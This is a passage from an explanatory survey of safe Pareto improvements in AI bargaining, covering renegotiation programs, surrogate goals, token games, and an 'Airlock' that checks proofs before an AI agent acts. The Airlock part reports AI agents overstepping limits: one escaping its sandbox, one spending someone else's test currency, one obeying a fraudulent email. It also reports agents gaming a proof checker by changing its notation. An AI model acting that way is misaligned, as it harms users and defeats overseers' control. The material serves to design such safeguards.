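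In a later research agenda, DiGiovanni concedes that this defence does not work for Algorithm 2 as written, and credits the objection to Lukas Finnveden. The extended program makes its fallback offer to any opponent that uses the algorithm, however tough. Suppose Person 2 would have accepted Slot 1, for a payoff of 1, to avoid a clash. Because the program now offers 1, 1 regardless, Person 2 gets 1 even by refusing Slot 1, and may get more if Person 1 gives way. Person 2 therefore has little to lose by refusing, and Person 1's payoff may fall from 3 to 1. DiGiovanni proposes making the offer only to opponents that don't toughen their terms in response to it, and says that this repair is apparently straightforward but still needs formal checking. The theorem holds given its assumptions, but Algorithm 2 as written gives players a reason to violate one of them.

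The agenda lists other conditions that the researchers would like to relax. One is that the players commit at the same time, although unpublished work suggests that the core argument may not need this. Another is that each player can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, not just what it does in the actual case. An AI that could only watch its opponent's behaviour could not tell whether the opponent had toughened its terms.

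### Why the guarantee stops there

In the Scheduling Game, the PMM is half of what each person would get from a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2. Proposition 5 shows that repeated renegotiation, with each round starting from the last round's result, need not close this gap. For any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave both players within that margin, even though both gain in every round.

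Suppose each person thinks they will almost certainly end up with 2.9 and the other will accept 1.1. Neither then has a reason to let the other have more than 1.1, so each raises their offer in tiny steps and stops there, and both end up with 1.1. Both were willing to reopen the deal at every stage, but each expected the other to make the large concession.

The proposition shows that such beliefs are possible, not that they are likely. Agents with more accurate beliefs could do much better than the PMM. But the proposition rules out a higher guarantee from these assumptions alone, so a higher guarantee requires further assumptions about the agents' beliefs.

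### Changing what a clash destroys

Renegotiation can replace a clash with a less destructive conflict instead of a settlement. In an example of DiGiovanni's, A and B bargain over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, and B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs make the same two demands, but when these clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The agents still fight, but what they are fighting over survives.

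Two agents can go further and agree to honour a simulated war. They bargain exactly as they otherwise would, and if bargaining fails, they simulate the war instead of fighting it and accept the result. Suppose a real war over the 100 units would destroy 40 of them, and A would win it 70% of the time. A expects 42 units from fighting and B expects 18. In a simulated war, the winner takes all 100, so A expects 70 and B expects 30. The stronger side keeps its advantage, so neither side has to accept the other's idea of a fair division. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight on behalf of their armies, as a historical precedent with important differences.

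If A loses the simulation, it gets nothing, whereas a real war would still bring it 42 on average, so the agreement works only if A cannot renege once it knows the result. The two sides also have to agree on a simulation beforehand, which raises the selection problem again, because each may insist on its own version if they disagree about the odds.

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that opponents will threaten it instead of something the agent values. This requires no agreement to reopen anything. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's data centre, worth 100 to A, unless A hands over 30 units. B would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. A builds a successor that also cares about an archive of no value to A, and that gives in to threats against the archive exactly as often as it would to threats against the data centre, say 70% of the time. B would lose only 4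 by deleting the archive.

| | B threatens the data centre | B threatens the archive |
|---|---|---|
| B's average gain | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| A's average loss, by its original values | 51 | 21 |

B prefers to threaten the archive because that threat is slightly easier to carry out. B demands as much as before and A gives in as often, but the 30% of cases in which A refuses now end in the loss of a worthless archive. DiGiovanni calls the successor's policy concession-equivalent because the successor responds to the substitute threat as it would to a real one. A can make the substitute threat even easier to carry out, to compensate B for the risk that the successor doesn't care about the archive after all.

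Unlike a renegotiation program, a surrogate goal leaves B's threat in force, to be carried out in full whenever A refuses, so it does not make the threat easier to believe. If B would have bluffed about the data centre, it may bluff about the archive too.

B must be able to confirm that A's successor has the new goal, which may be easier than checking how a program would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. Developers could accidentally rule them out, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, which it could not get if humans were unreachable during a crisis. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that situation, though developers would then have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applied.

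### Promises that others can check only afterwards

Renegotiation programs require agents to read each other's code, and surrogate goals require them to verify each other's values. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) ask what agents can achieve without either, using promises that others can check only by watching what happens, as a court or a business partner would. Contracts or reputation can back such promises, which place no conditions on how anyone reaches a decision.

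The simplest safe Pareto improvement is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, who is not a lawyer. Whatever Bob does, Alice gains by putting loopholes in the fine print, so he insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If she publicly promises to leave out loopholes, and breaking the promise would hurt her reputation more than the loopholes would benefit her, Bob can accept a more complex contract. They still have to decide how much each will demand, but every combination of demands now gives each of them a payoff exactly 1 higher than before. They should therefore make the same demands as before, and both end up better off.

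Players can also promise to settle a dispute through a token game, whose moves serve only to determine what the players must do next. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

| | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first announces, the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
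| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The countries write "navy" or "announcement" on slips of paper and reveal them together. The pair of words determines which lottery over real actions they run. If both wrote "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether both make announcements or fight a real naval war, for an average payoff of −4 each. The other token payoffs come from lotteries that sometimes let one country claim the whole seaway. Each token payoff equals 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the two games have the same structure. The countries should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game, and no result is worse for either than the original one.

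This works only if the countries fight when the coin lands on war. Both would then prefer peace, which is worth 2 to each, the same as conceding in the token game. If they expect to call off the war, a country loses nothing by writing "navy", and we no longer have reason to think it will play the token game as it would have played the original. The improvement therefore stays safe only if the countries rule out renegotiating the war, even though that is the outcome both would most like to escape.

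Token games also fail in some cases where renegotiation programs succeed. To keep the original game's structure, a token game can only multiply each player's payoffs by a fixed number and add a fixed amount. In the contest over the 100 units, the outcomes 60–40 and 40–60 are already efficient, so no lottery can improve on either and A's payoffs of 60 and 40 must stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so the deadlock stays at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that token games fail in the same way in any two-player game where at least two different payoff pairs that might arise by default cannot be improved. The Scheduling Game is another case.

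Their last type of promise avoids this problem. If every player can credibly reveal what it would have done by default, they can all promise to replace any default outcome with a better one. A and B could then turn 0, 0 into 40, 40 without changing any other outcome. Such an SPI exists whenever some outcome that might arise by default can be improved. But players rarely have proof of what they would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player known to copy a public figure or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper, who would have such proof. Programs that can read each other have it more generally, because each program contains its default.

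One player can sometimes make such a promise alone. In an example that Oesterheld and Conitzer also use, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource. Robot 1 gains by stealing from the resource, so Robot 2 guards it, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner promises that Robot 1 will pick whichever project it would have picked anyway, but will not steal. Robot 2 can then stop guarding, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose. When both robots would have picked the first project, the owners' payoffs rise from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3.

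Finding such improvements can be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has an improvement based on giving up actions is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is similarly hard when only one player can commit to change its default. It is easier for token games with lotteries and for promises in which every player reveals its default, where the time a computer needs to check for improvements grows manageably with the size of the game. An AI might search for improvements faster than people, but these results suggest that it would miss some in large games.

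### Open to one change and closed to the rest

A renegotiation program specifies, as part of the commitment, when it will reopen. Suppose A and B each submit a program that demands 60 but accepts 40 each instead of deadlock if the other program does the same. Neither has lowered its demand, and only the deadlock outcome changes. A still gets 60 if B demands 40, and B still gets nothing if it demands 60 without being willing to renegotiate.

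The size of the fallback determines whether A's demand remains effective. An equal split after a clash would weaken the demand, just as the prospect of fresh talks did, because B could again get 50 by insisting. With a fallback of 40, the PMM in this game, B gets no more by insisting against a locked-in demand than by conceding.

But a fallback of 40 each leaves 20 units unclaimed, so once the programs reach it, both agents would gain by reopening the deal again to share them. If B expects an even split of the 20, insisting is again worth 50 to B. The programs must therefore carry out only the renegotiation written into them. A program game rules out any further renegotiation because each program runs once and then the game ends. If the agents continue to exist after the deal, however, their successors or owners could reopen it to divide the last 20 units.

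The programs must also refuse to help an opponent that has not agreed to renegotiate. If B submits a plain program that always demands 60, A's program has to accept a deadlock at 0. If A's owner could step in and settle for 40, B would get 60 by staying out of the arrangement and only 40 by joining it and clashing, so it would have no reason to join.

Even when a program is closed in all these ways, B loses nothing by insisting on 60 against a willing partner, and gains if A demands only 40. This raises the separate question of whether agents that expect a fallback will demand more from the start.

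## Whether the option to reopen makes agents demand more

People with insurance may take less care because someone else will pay for part of any damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and DiGiovanni compares it to a problem with SPIs. A renegotiation program keeps the demand its owner gave it, but an owner who expects the program to soften any clash may choose a higher demand. If both owners do so, they may clash so often that renegotiating leaves them no better off.

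### How a fallback changes the demand

Suppose again that A and B each demand 60 or 40, and that reopening a clash gives each of them *f* instead of 0. (The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.) An agent that demands 40 gets 40 whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the other takes 40, demanding 60 brings 60*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) on average, so it is the better choice when

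*p* > (40 − *f*)/(60 − *f*).

With no fallback, an agent should demand 60 if it thinks the probability that the other will take 40 is above two thirds, as before. With a fallback of 20, this threshold falls to one half. With a fallback of 40, it falls to zero, so the agent should demand 60 if it sees any chance that the other will take 40.

The loss from this depends on how far demands rise. One possibility is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random with the same odds and neither can gain by changing its own. An agent will randomise only if both demands bring it the same average payoff. Demanding 40 always brings 40, so each agent expects 40 whatever the fallback.

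| Fallback *f* | Chance that each demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff if demands adjust | Average payoff if demands stay as they were at *f* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 40 | 42.2 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 40 | 43.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 44.4 |

The agents' higher demands cancel the whole gain from the fallback. If they had kept demanding 60 a third of the time, they would have clashed in one dealing out of nine, and a fallback of 40 would have raised their average to about 44.4.

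This is only one of several equilibria. If A always demands 60 and B always takes 40, they never clash, so the fallback makes no difference. The agents may also be wrong about each other. If each is 90% sure that the other will yield, both demand 60 with or without a fallback, and the fallback raises their payoffs from 0 to 40. So the objection applies most to agents that judge each other accurately and adjust their demands, and least to agents that would have demanded 60 anyway. In a game with more options, though, those agents could demand 70 or 80.

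Demands can also rise without anyone planning it. Suppose many owners' delegates meet at random, a third of them demand 60 and the rest demand 40, and two that both demand 60 clash and fall back to 40 each. Delegates that demand 60 earn 53.3 on average, and those that demand 40 earn 40. If owners copy whichever type has earned more, every delegate will end up demanding 60 and earning 40.

### Cheaper threats and higher ransoms

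Surrogate goals face a related problem, because they work by making a substitute threat slightly easier to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models the effect. Carrying out a threat costs the target *T* and the threatener *C*, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. If the two sides cannot agree, they expect to lose α*T* and α*C*. If the target pays a ransom *R* instead, it gains α*T* − *R* relative to disagreement and the threatener gains α*C* + *R*. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, which happens when they are equal, so

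*R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2.

The ransom rises as *C* falls. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's data centre, which would cost A 100 and B 5. If A found the threat fully credible and the two bargained by this rule, A would pay 47.5. If A's successor cared just as much about the worthless archive, and deleting it cost B only 4, the successor would pay 48. The extra 0.5 is a small price for ensuring that any threat B carries out destroys only the archive. The increase is larger if the lower cost also makes the threat easier to believe. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.6 as *C* fell from 5 to 4, the ransom would rise from 23.75 to 28.8.

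A must also know how attractive each threat is to B. Baumann counts private information about this as one of two main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose that destroying the data centre would cost B either 5 or 2, and A can't tell which. An archive that costs B 4 to delete diverts the threat only if destroying the data centre would cost B 5. To divert it in both cases, deletion would have to cost B less than 2. If it cost 1, a B that would have lost 5 by destroying the data centre could extract 49.5 instead of 47.5.

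### Keeping demands where they were

Joining an SPI can protect B only if A's demands meet some condition. DiGiovanni gives provisional definitions of two candidates. Participation independence requires A's demands to be the same as if B had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if A had known, before setting them, that B would not join.

Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not B joins, so joining does not worsen B's bargaining position. This condition holds automatically in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, because the players choose their programs independently and A's choice cannot respond to B's.

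For the same reason, participation independence does not prevent the loss in the table. Suppose A expects a fallback of 40 and so submits a program that always demands 60. A would have submitted the same program if B had turned out not to take part, so the condition holds, even though A chose 60 only because it expected the fallback. DiGiovanni gives a similar case where an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out. Foreknowledge independence rules out both cases. In the running example, each agent would still demand 60 a third of the time, and the average would stay at 44.4.

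Foreknowledge independence would also protect agents that don't use SPIs. Suppose users of SPIs always demand 60 because they expect a fallback, while outsiders still demand 60 a third of the time. A user and an outsider then deadlock a third of the time, up from a ninth, and the outsider's average falls from 40 to 26.7. If outsiders make up more than a third of the agents that a user meets, the user ends up in more real deadlocks than if SPIs had never been invented. DiGiovanni lists avoiding this kind of backfire as an attraction of the condition. Some researchers consider the condition necessary, but DiGiovanni is less sure what the precise argument for that is.

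This condition is also much harder to satisfy. A would have to act as if it could not rely on an SPI, and it may have made relevant choices over many years. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, imagines instructing an AI to manage his resources in 20 years' time. He writes that it would be a problem if knowing he would use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems. An owner might not notice doing this. The condition is easier to meet in a single isolated interaction, where one delegate makes every relevant decision and has no reason to care that a clash is harmless to its owner.

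Another safeguard is to offer a fallback that is no better for the other agent than conceding completely, which in the running example means *f* can't exceed 40. B then gains nothing by refusing a demand that A has visibly locked in. But the limit does not keep demands down when B is unsure what A will demand, because with *f* at 40, B risks nothing by insisting and might still get 60. A lower fallback would restore some of the risk, but any fallback above 0 lowers the threshold for demanding 60. The limit therefore protects A's demand once it is in place, while foreknowledge independence concerns how A and B choose their demands to begin with.

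### Counterparts that stay outside

Agent A may worry that agents that refuse to participate in SPIs will demand more from it because it participates. Participation independence does not address this worry, since it governs only what participants do. DiGiovanni and colleagues address it by assuming that the players are certain nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni gives a reason to think the option to reopen need not make agents demand more. Suppose A extends its fallback only to agents that do not bargain harder against users of SPIs. An agent that bargained harder would lose the fallback that made doing so less risky, so it would have no reason to. The argument depends on the offer being conditional, as it is in the proposed repair to Algorithm 2 but not in the published version.

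The argument also assumes that agents set their demands using detailed information about each other. They might instead rely on a crude signal, such as whether the other uses SPIs at all. Suppose B thinks that 60% of agents in general take 40, but that 75% of those using SPIs do, because it regards them as cautious. If B demands 60 only when it thinks the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to take 40, it will demand 60 from SPI users and 40 from everyone else. If A demands 60, it then gets 60 when B doesn't know that it uses SPIs and 0 when B knows. A would do better to hide its willingness to renegotiate, or to give it up.

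B may have a good reason to rely on the crude signal, because an agent that studies its opponent closely may discover a commitment and give in to it, as in a commitment race. DiGiovanni credits this objection to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. Nobody has yet shown how much of the theorem would still hold if it is right.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

Even if nobody punishes participation, an agent may prefer another option to the SPI. Oesterheld identified this gap in his own justification for SPIs, which compares an SPI only with the default.

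The running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each agent demands 60 a third of the time by default, and the SPI gives each agent 40 whenever they clash. Each agent can keep demanding 60 a third of the time, as intended, or start demanding it every time. These are the average payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps its old odds | B always demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old odds | 44.4, 44.4 | 40, 53.3 |
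| A always demands 60 | 53.3, 40 | 40, 40 |

Both agents prefer the top left cell to the default, which gives them 40. But if either agent keeps its old odds, the other does better still by always demanding 60. So each agent has a reason to deviate from the SPI, although it is safe compared with the default.

DiGiovanni suggests looking for changes that are SPIs relative to any set of programs, so that no default has special status. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues are meant to provide such changes. If nobody punishes renegotiation, A has no reason to switch to a program without the renegotiation clause, because it could add the clause to that program too.

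This fills the gap Oesterheld described, but it does not stop demands from rising, because the theorem compares each program with its own renegotiating version. The theorem holds for a program that always demands 60, even if A would never have considered that program without the prospect of renegotiation.

### Why the order of commitments matters

Oesterheld also suggests that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before deciding whether to make other commitments. DiGiovanni explains why the order might matter. An agent that has already adopted the surrogate goal really cares about the substitute target, so it does not want its policy on threats to invite threats against that target. An agent that sets the policy first has nothing at stake in the substitute.

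In the archive example, B earned slightly more by threatening the archive than by threatening the data centre because A's successor gave in to both threats 70% of the time. If A fixes the successor's policy before giving it the surrogate goal, A has an incentive to make it refuse threats against the archive more often, because A does not care about the archive. But A can lower the 70% rate by less than one percentage point. If the successor gives in to threats against the archive less than about 69.1% of the time, B does better by threatening the data centre, and the surrogate goal no longer protects the data centre in the 30% of cases where it would have saved it.

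An agent that has already made a commitment may be unable to take either step. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms. In implementation lock-out, an early agent or its developers leave its successors unable to carry out an SPI. A crude commitment can cause this. Suppose an early version of A, which has never considered SPIs, builds a successor that can only demand 60. B later submits a renegotiation program that also demands 60 but would accept 40 each after a clash. A's successor would lose nothing by agreeing, but it cannot, so both get 0. A rule against an AI changing its own values without human approval is another case, because it could block surrogate goals during a crisis.

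In incentive lock-out, the agents can still use an SPI, but at least one of them no longer wants to. This could happen if A raised its demand because it expected an SPI to soften the consequences. B can see that A has demanded more than it otherwise would have, and may refuse the SPI so as not to reward this. B then loses the fallback in this dealing, but a known policy of refusing gives future opponents a reason not to inflate their demands.

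A hasty commitment can lock agents out of SPIs, but so can a late one if an SPI is harder to arrange for the agent that moves second. DiGiovanni proposes a checklist of simple risk factors that AI systems and their overseers could consult before committing, and tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. DiGiovanni also warns that training a model to avoid lock-out could have large and harmful side effects on its other behaviour, which is one reason to focus on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than on the model's general bargaining style.

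### Whether capable agents would use SPIs anyway

There is a straightforward case that advanced AI systems will find and use SPIs without help. Agents that understand SPIs can gain from them even if they distrust each other's motives and disagree about what is fair, so a capable system that saw a damaging clash coming would have strong reason to look for one. DiGiovanni agrees that AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, and argues only that this is not overwhelmingly likely.

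One reason for doubt is that the agents that make the first lasting commitments may be much less capable than the ones that inherit them. A system that is good at other tasks may still be careless about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. DiGiovanni reports, from experience rather than a formal test, that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs even with plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks. Later systems may not correct the mistakes of earlier ones. An agent's attitude to decision theory affects whether it wants to use SPIs, and an agent that reasons by one theory will not necessarily come to see it as wrong. SPIs may also arrive too late, after a conflict has begun.

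Agents also have little reason to take on the verification that an SPI requires if they expect higher demands to use up the gains, as in the equilibrium where each gets 40 at every fallback. Outsiders might still want them to. A war that destroys what two AI systems are fighting over can harm many people who have no part in the bargaining, and replacing it with a harmless clash would help those people even if the two systems gained nothing. But the agents would have to arrange the SPI, and they would not be the ones that benefit most.

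The agenda gives no probability that AI systems will adopt SPIs, and the arguments on each side rest on judgement. Those arguments support keeping the option open where that takes little effort. They give less support to a major effort to build SPIs into systems now, before anyone has settled what conditions the systems' demands would have to meet.

### Moving first and checking what would have happened

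The theorems assume that agents commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni wants to know what changes if one agent can announce its commitment first and so influence the other's choice. In the running example, the first mover seems to have less use for a fallback. If A visibly commits to demanding 60 and offers nothing after a clash, B takes 40 and A gets 60. If A offers a fallback of 40, B gets 40 whether it concedes or insists, so A may end up with 40 instead of 60.

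A could avoid this by offering 39. B would then lose 1 by insisting, so it should concede. If B had already locked in 60 without seeing A's commitment, A would get 39 from the fallback rather than 0, as long as B's program also renegotiates. So a first mover may want to offer slightly less than the other agent would get by conceding. This is an inference from the example, and it assumes that B cannot commit to rejecting such an offer.

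A first mover's decision whether to use a renegotiation program could also signal private information to the second mover, as DiGiovanni and colleagues note. If B does not know how much a clash would hurt A, it might read A's fallback offer as evidence that the damage would be severe, and hold out for more.

More speculatively, DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AI systems could base their commitments on both the other agent's commitment and the beliefs and decision theory that led to it. B might then be able to tell whether A had demanded 60 because it expected a fallback, and could withhold the fallback if so. That would give A a reason to satisfy foreknowledge independence. But B would need to inspect how A arrived at its program, which the program alone cannot show.

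Participation independence requires something similar on a smaller scale. B has to know how A's program would have treated B if B had not taken part, which requires reading A's code. DiGiovanni asks whether a surrogate goal could make this unnecessary. A would give its AI the new goal and let it do all the bargaining. B would mainly need to verify the change of goal, because an AI that cares about the substitute has no reason to bargain more aggressively over it, though B would also have to confirm that A had kept no way to intervene and had not fixed the AI's demands beforehand. Whether agents could do without exact knowledge of each other's counterfactual behaviour in this way remains an open question on the agenda.

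## Enforcement by software outside the agent

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require B to verify the goals or code of A's agent. B could instead rely on separate software that limits what the agent can do, just as a bank's computers block a withdrawal larger than the balance, whatever the customer intends.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that act through tools such as email, booking sites and payment services. The agent sends each request to a program called the Airlock, which carries it out only if the agent also supplies a mathematical proof that the action respects a signed contract. The method adapts proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

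### A contract for a three-night trip

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can check. It has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to bookings, including fees.
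- The passport may go only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A language model gives the ratings, using a prompt that both sides fix when they sign. Before work starts, the Airlock takes custody of the passport and 300 euros, which it holds in escrow until the work is done. The 300 euros is the agency's payment and is separate from the travel budget.

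Each request then goes through the same steps.

1. The Airlock shows the agent the current records, except for anything the contract hides, such as the contents of the passport.
2. The agent names a tool and an input, for example a hotel, a night and a maximum price, and attaches a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish.
4. A small proof checker tests the proof.
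5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes the booking and records the result. Otherwise it does nothing and tells the agent why.

The statement in step 3 depends on the clauses, C, and on a model of the tool, which specifies every state that using the tool might lead to. Let *v* be what the agent can see. For every state *s* that satisfies C and would look like *v* to the agent, the proof must show that

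- the model allows at least one resulting state *s*′, and
- every *s*′ that the model allows satisfies C.

The second condition applies to every outcome in the model, so it covers violations caused by bad luck as well as by bad intentions. Without the first condition, a request for which the model allowed no outcome would pass automatically, because no outcome could violate C.

The proof for the budget is simple arithmetic. After committing 900 euros to the first night, the agent must show that the next booking, at its maximum price, keeps the total at or below 2,000. It could then, for example, spend 500 on each of the other two nights. A fixed limit of 600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would rule out the first booking.

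Ciliberto and colleagues follow an untrustworthy agent through this contract. The agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. It then finds the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books it. Later, an email that claims to come from the visa office asks for the passport at an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock refuses because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock rejects the Belvedere booking and the passport transfer because the agent cannot prove that they respect the clauses, without detecting the commission or the fraud.

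Finding a proof takes time, and prices or bookings may change in the meantime. The Airlock therefore runs its own control routine at regular intervals, and each proof must remain valid for a stated number of these intervals. The control routine can also act without the agent. In another example, an agent runs cloud-computing jobs on a budget, and the Airlock reserves enough money to shut them down. If the jobs cost 10 an hour and take half an hour to stop, the Airlock has to begin the shutdown while at least 5 of the budget remains.

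The Airlock pays the agency the 300 euros only when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. It does not ask the family first, so the family cannot withhold payment for finished work. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without this proof, the Airlock refunds the family.

### What the proofs cover and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, for every possible agent and every sequence of requests. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. They provide computer-checkable versions of the proofs. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious or obeys a fraudulent email, because the agent can contribute only requests and proofs.

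The theorem does not guarantee that the family gets its trip, because an agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, and a payment service may fail to complete a transfer. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough on real tasks, so the evidence for the system is mathematical rather than practical.

The guarantee also depends on the agent acting only through the Airlock. An agent that holds the payment password can spend the money directly. If the designers included everything such an agent might do in the tool models, no request could be proved safe, and the Airlock would reject them all. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the network or to passwords. OpenAI's August 2026 incident report shows that agents under test have reached systems outside their sandbox. According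 to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026), the company later disclosed that a research model had spent someone else's test currency to deploy a smart contract. An Airlock's sandbox would have to block the agent's access to such funds.

The tool models must also match what happens in the world. If the Airlock counted spending only when receipts arrived, the agent could commit 2,700 euros by sending three payment instructions of 900 euros each before the first receipt. The Airlock therefore records each payment's limit before it contacts the payment provider. This protects the budget only if the provider never charges more than the limit. Similarly, a genuine booking confirmation proves that the hotel accepted the booking, but the hotel may cancel it later.

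Finally, the contract has to match what the parties intend. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. A hotel could also write its description to win a high rating from the language model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI systems could search for such loopholes and show them to the parties before they sign.

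Agents can also subvert the proofs themselves. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents altered the notation in a proof-checking system, so that a valid proof no longer established the intended claim. The Airlock therefore writes the statement to be proved rather than accepting the agent's version.

### Checking which software is running

None of this protects the family if the agency can secretly run a different Airlock. Remote attestation lets someone check which software is running on a distant machine. Some processors can load a program into protected memory, compute a fingerprint of its code and sign the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The family compares this fingerprint with that of the published Airlock code. If the two match, the family knows what the machine is running without trusting the machine's owner. It still has to trust the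 manufacturer, and the processor has to resist physical tampering.

Program games assume that the code that runs is the code the other side read, and attestation could verify this. The Airlock's limits apply to whichever agent is inside, so they still hold if the owner retrains or replaces the agent after inspection.

It covers fewer commitments than a program game does, though, because the Airlock never examines how the agent chooses its actions. B can learn that A's agent will never accept less than 60, but not what it will demand above that. Participation independence requires the agent to make the same demand it would have made if B had stayed out of an SPI, and B can't learn whether this holds either. To show that it does, A would have to write its bargaining rule into the contract and leave the agent no choice.

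Attestation also does not ensure that the machine stays on. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock because the parties check the software rather than the host, but their theorem assumes that the software keeps running as specified. A host who shut it down would also prevent the refund at the deadline. Spending limits already in place would still hold if the payment provider enforced them.

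### Changes that both parties want

Ciliberto and colleagues offer a guarantee against breach, but this guarantee does not prevent the parties from agreeing to change the terms or from signing a second contract that undoes the first. They mention revisions only in connection with negotiating the contract, and do not discuss how parties might amend a signed contract by joint consent.

The design does make some changes harder. The Airlock refuses to start a contract over a system where another is already active, so the parties can't simply load new terms over the old ones. They could include an amendment tool that works only if both have signed the new terms. Without such a tool, the running contract has no way to change its clauses. These points are inferences from how the Airlock works, and Ciliberto and colleagues do not make them.

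The parties can still act outside the Airlock. If the family decides after a week that it would be happy with the Hotel Belvedere, the Airlock will still refuse to let the agent book it, but the family can book a room itself and settle the fee privately with the agency. The family cannot bypass the Airlock in this way with the passport, which stays there until the contract closes. The Airlock can therefore hold the parties to their terms only as far as it controls what they need to depart from them.

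A demand in bargaining is even easier to undo. Suppose A's owner places A's successor in an Airlock with a clause that it may never accept less than 60 of the 100 units. The successor cannot give way, but A's owner can promise B a side payment of 10 units if B accepts 40. The successor then takes 60, the clause holds, and each side ends with 50. If B expects this offer, it has no reason to accept 40 without it. Putting all 100 units in the Airlock's custody would not prevent this, because A's owner could pay the 10 from other funds.

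Where no such side payment is possible, for instance because A's owner is unreachable, an Airlock could strengthen threats as well as promises. Leskelä argued that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. With attestation, the threatener can send the signed fingerprint unasked, so the target only has to check it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that credible commitments can support threats and harmful coordination, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

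### The DAO and the fork that reversed it

Smart contracts have been in use much longer than Airlocks. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the Ethereum blockchain and run each contract's code, so no single operator can stop it or alter the result. If the conditions for a payment are met, the code pays out even if one of the parties objects.

The best-known exception is The DAO, an investment fund that existed as a smart contract. In 2016, its investors put in roughly one seventh of all existing ether, Ethereum's currency. That June, an attacker drained about 3.6 million ether by exploiting code that let an investor withdraw the same money repeatedly before the program updated the balance. The program had run as written, and its rules also prevented the attacker from moving the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to respond.

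In July, most of the computers on the network switched to new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. This was a hard fork, a change that splits the network unless everyone adopts it. Some users refused, arguing that the code should be final, and continued with the old version, now known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

The enforcers chose not to enforce the outcome, and the attacker never consented, so this was not a renegotiation between the parties to the contract. The enforcers acted only after an unusually large loss, and most disputes would not attract such attention. Enforcers have also refused to step in. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, which froze more than 500,000 ether. Another fork, proposed to release the money, did not win enough support, and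 the money stayed frozen. Two agents with a small contract can probably rely on the network to leave it alone. An AI system that locked up a large share of a blockchain's wealth would have less reason to expect that.

### Contracts with replaceable code

Most changes to smart contracts need no fork. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) describes the usual method. Users deal with a contract called a proxy, which stores the data and forwards each request to a second contract that contains the rules. Nobody can edit the code of either contract, but whoever controls the proxy can point it to a different second contract. The same address then applies new rules to the same money. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) lists six upgrade methods in common use.

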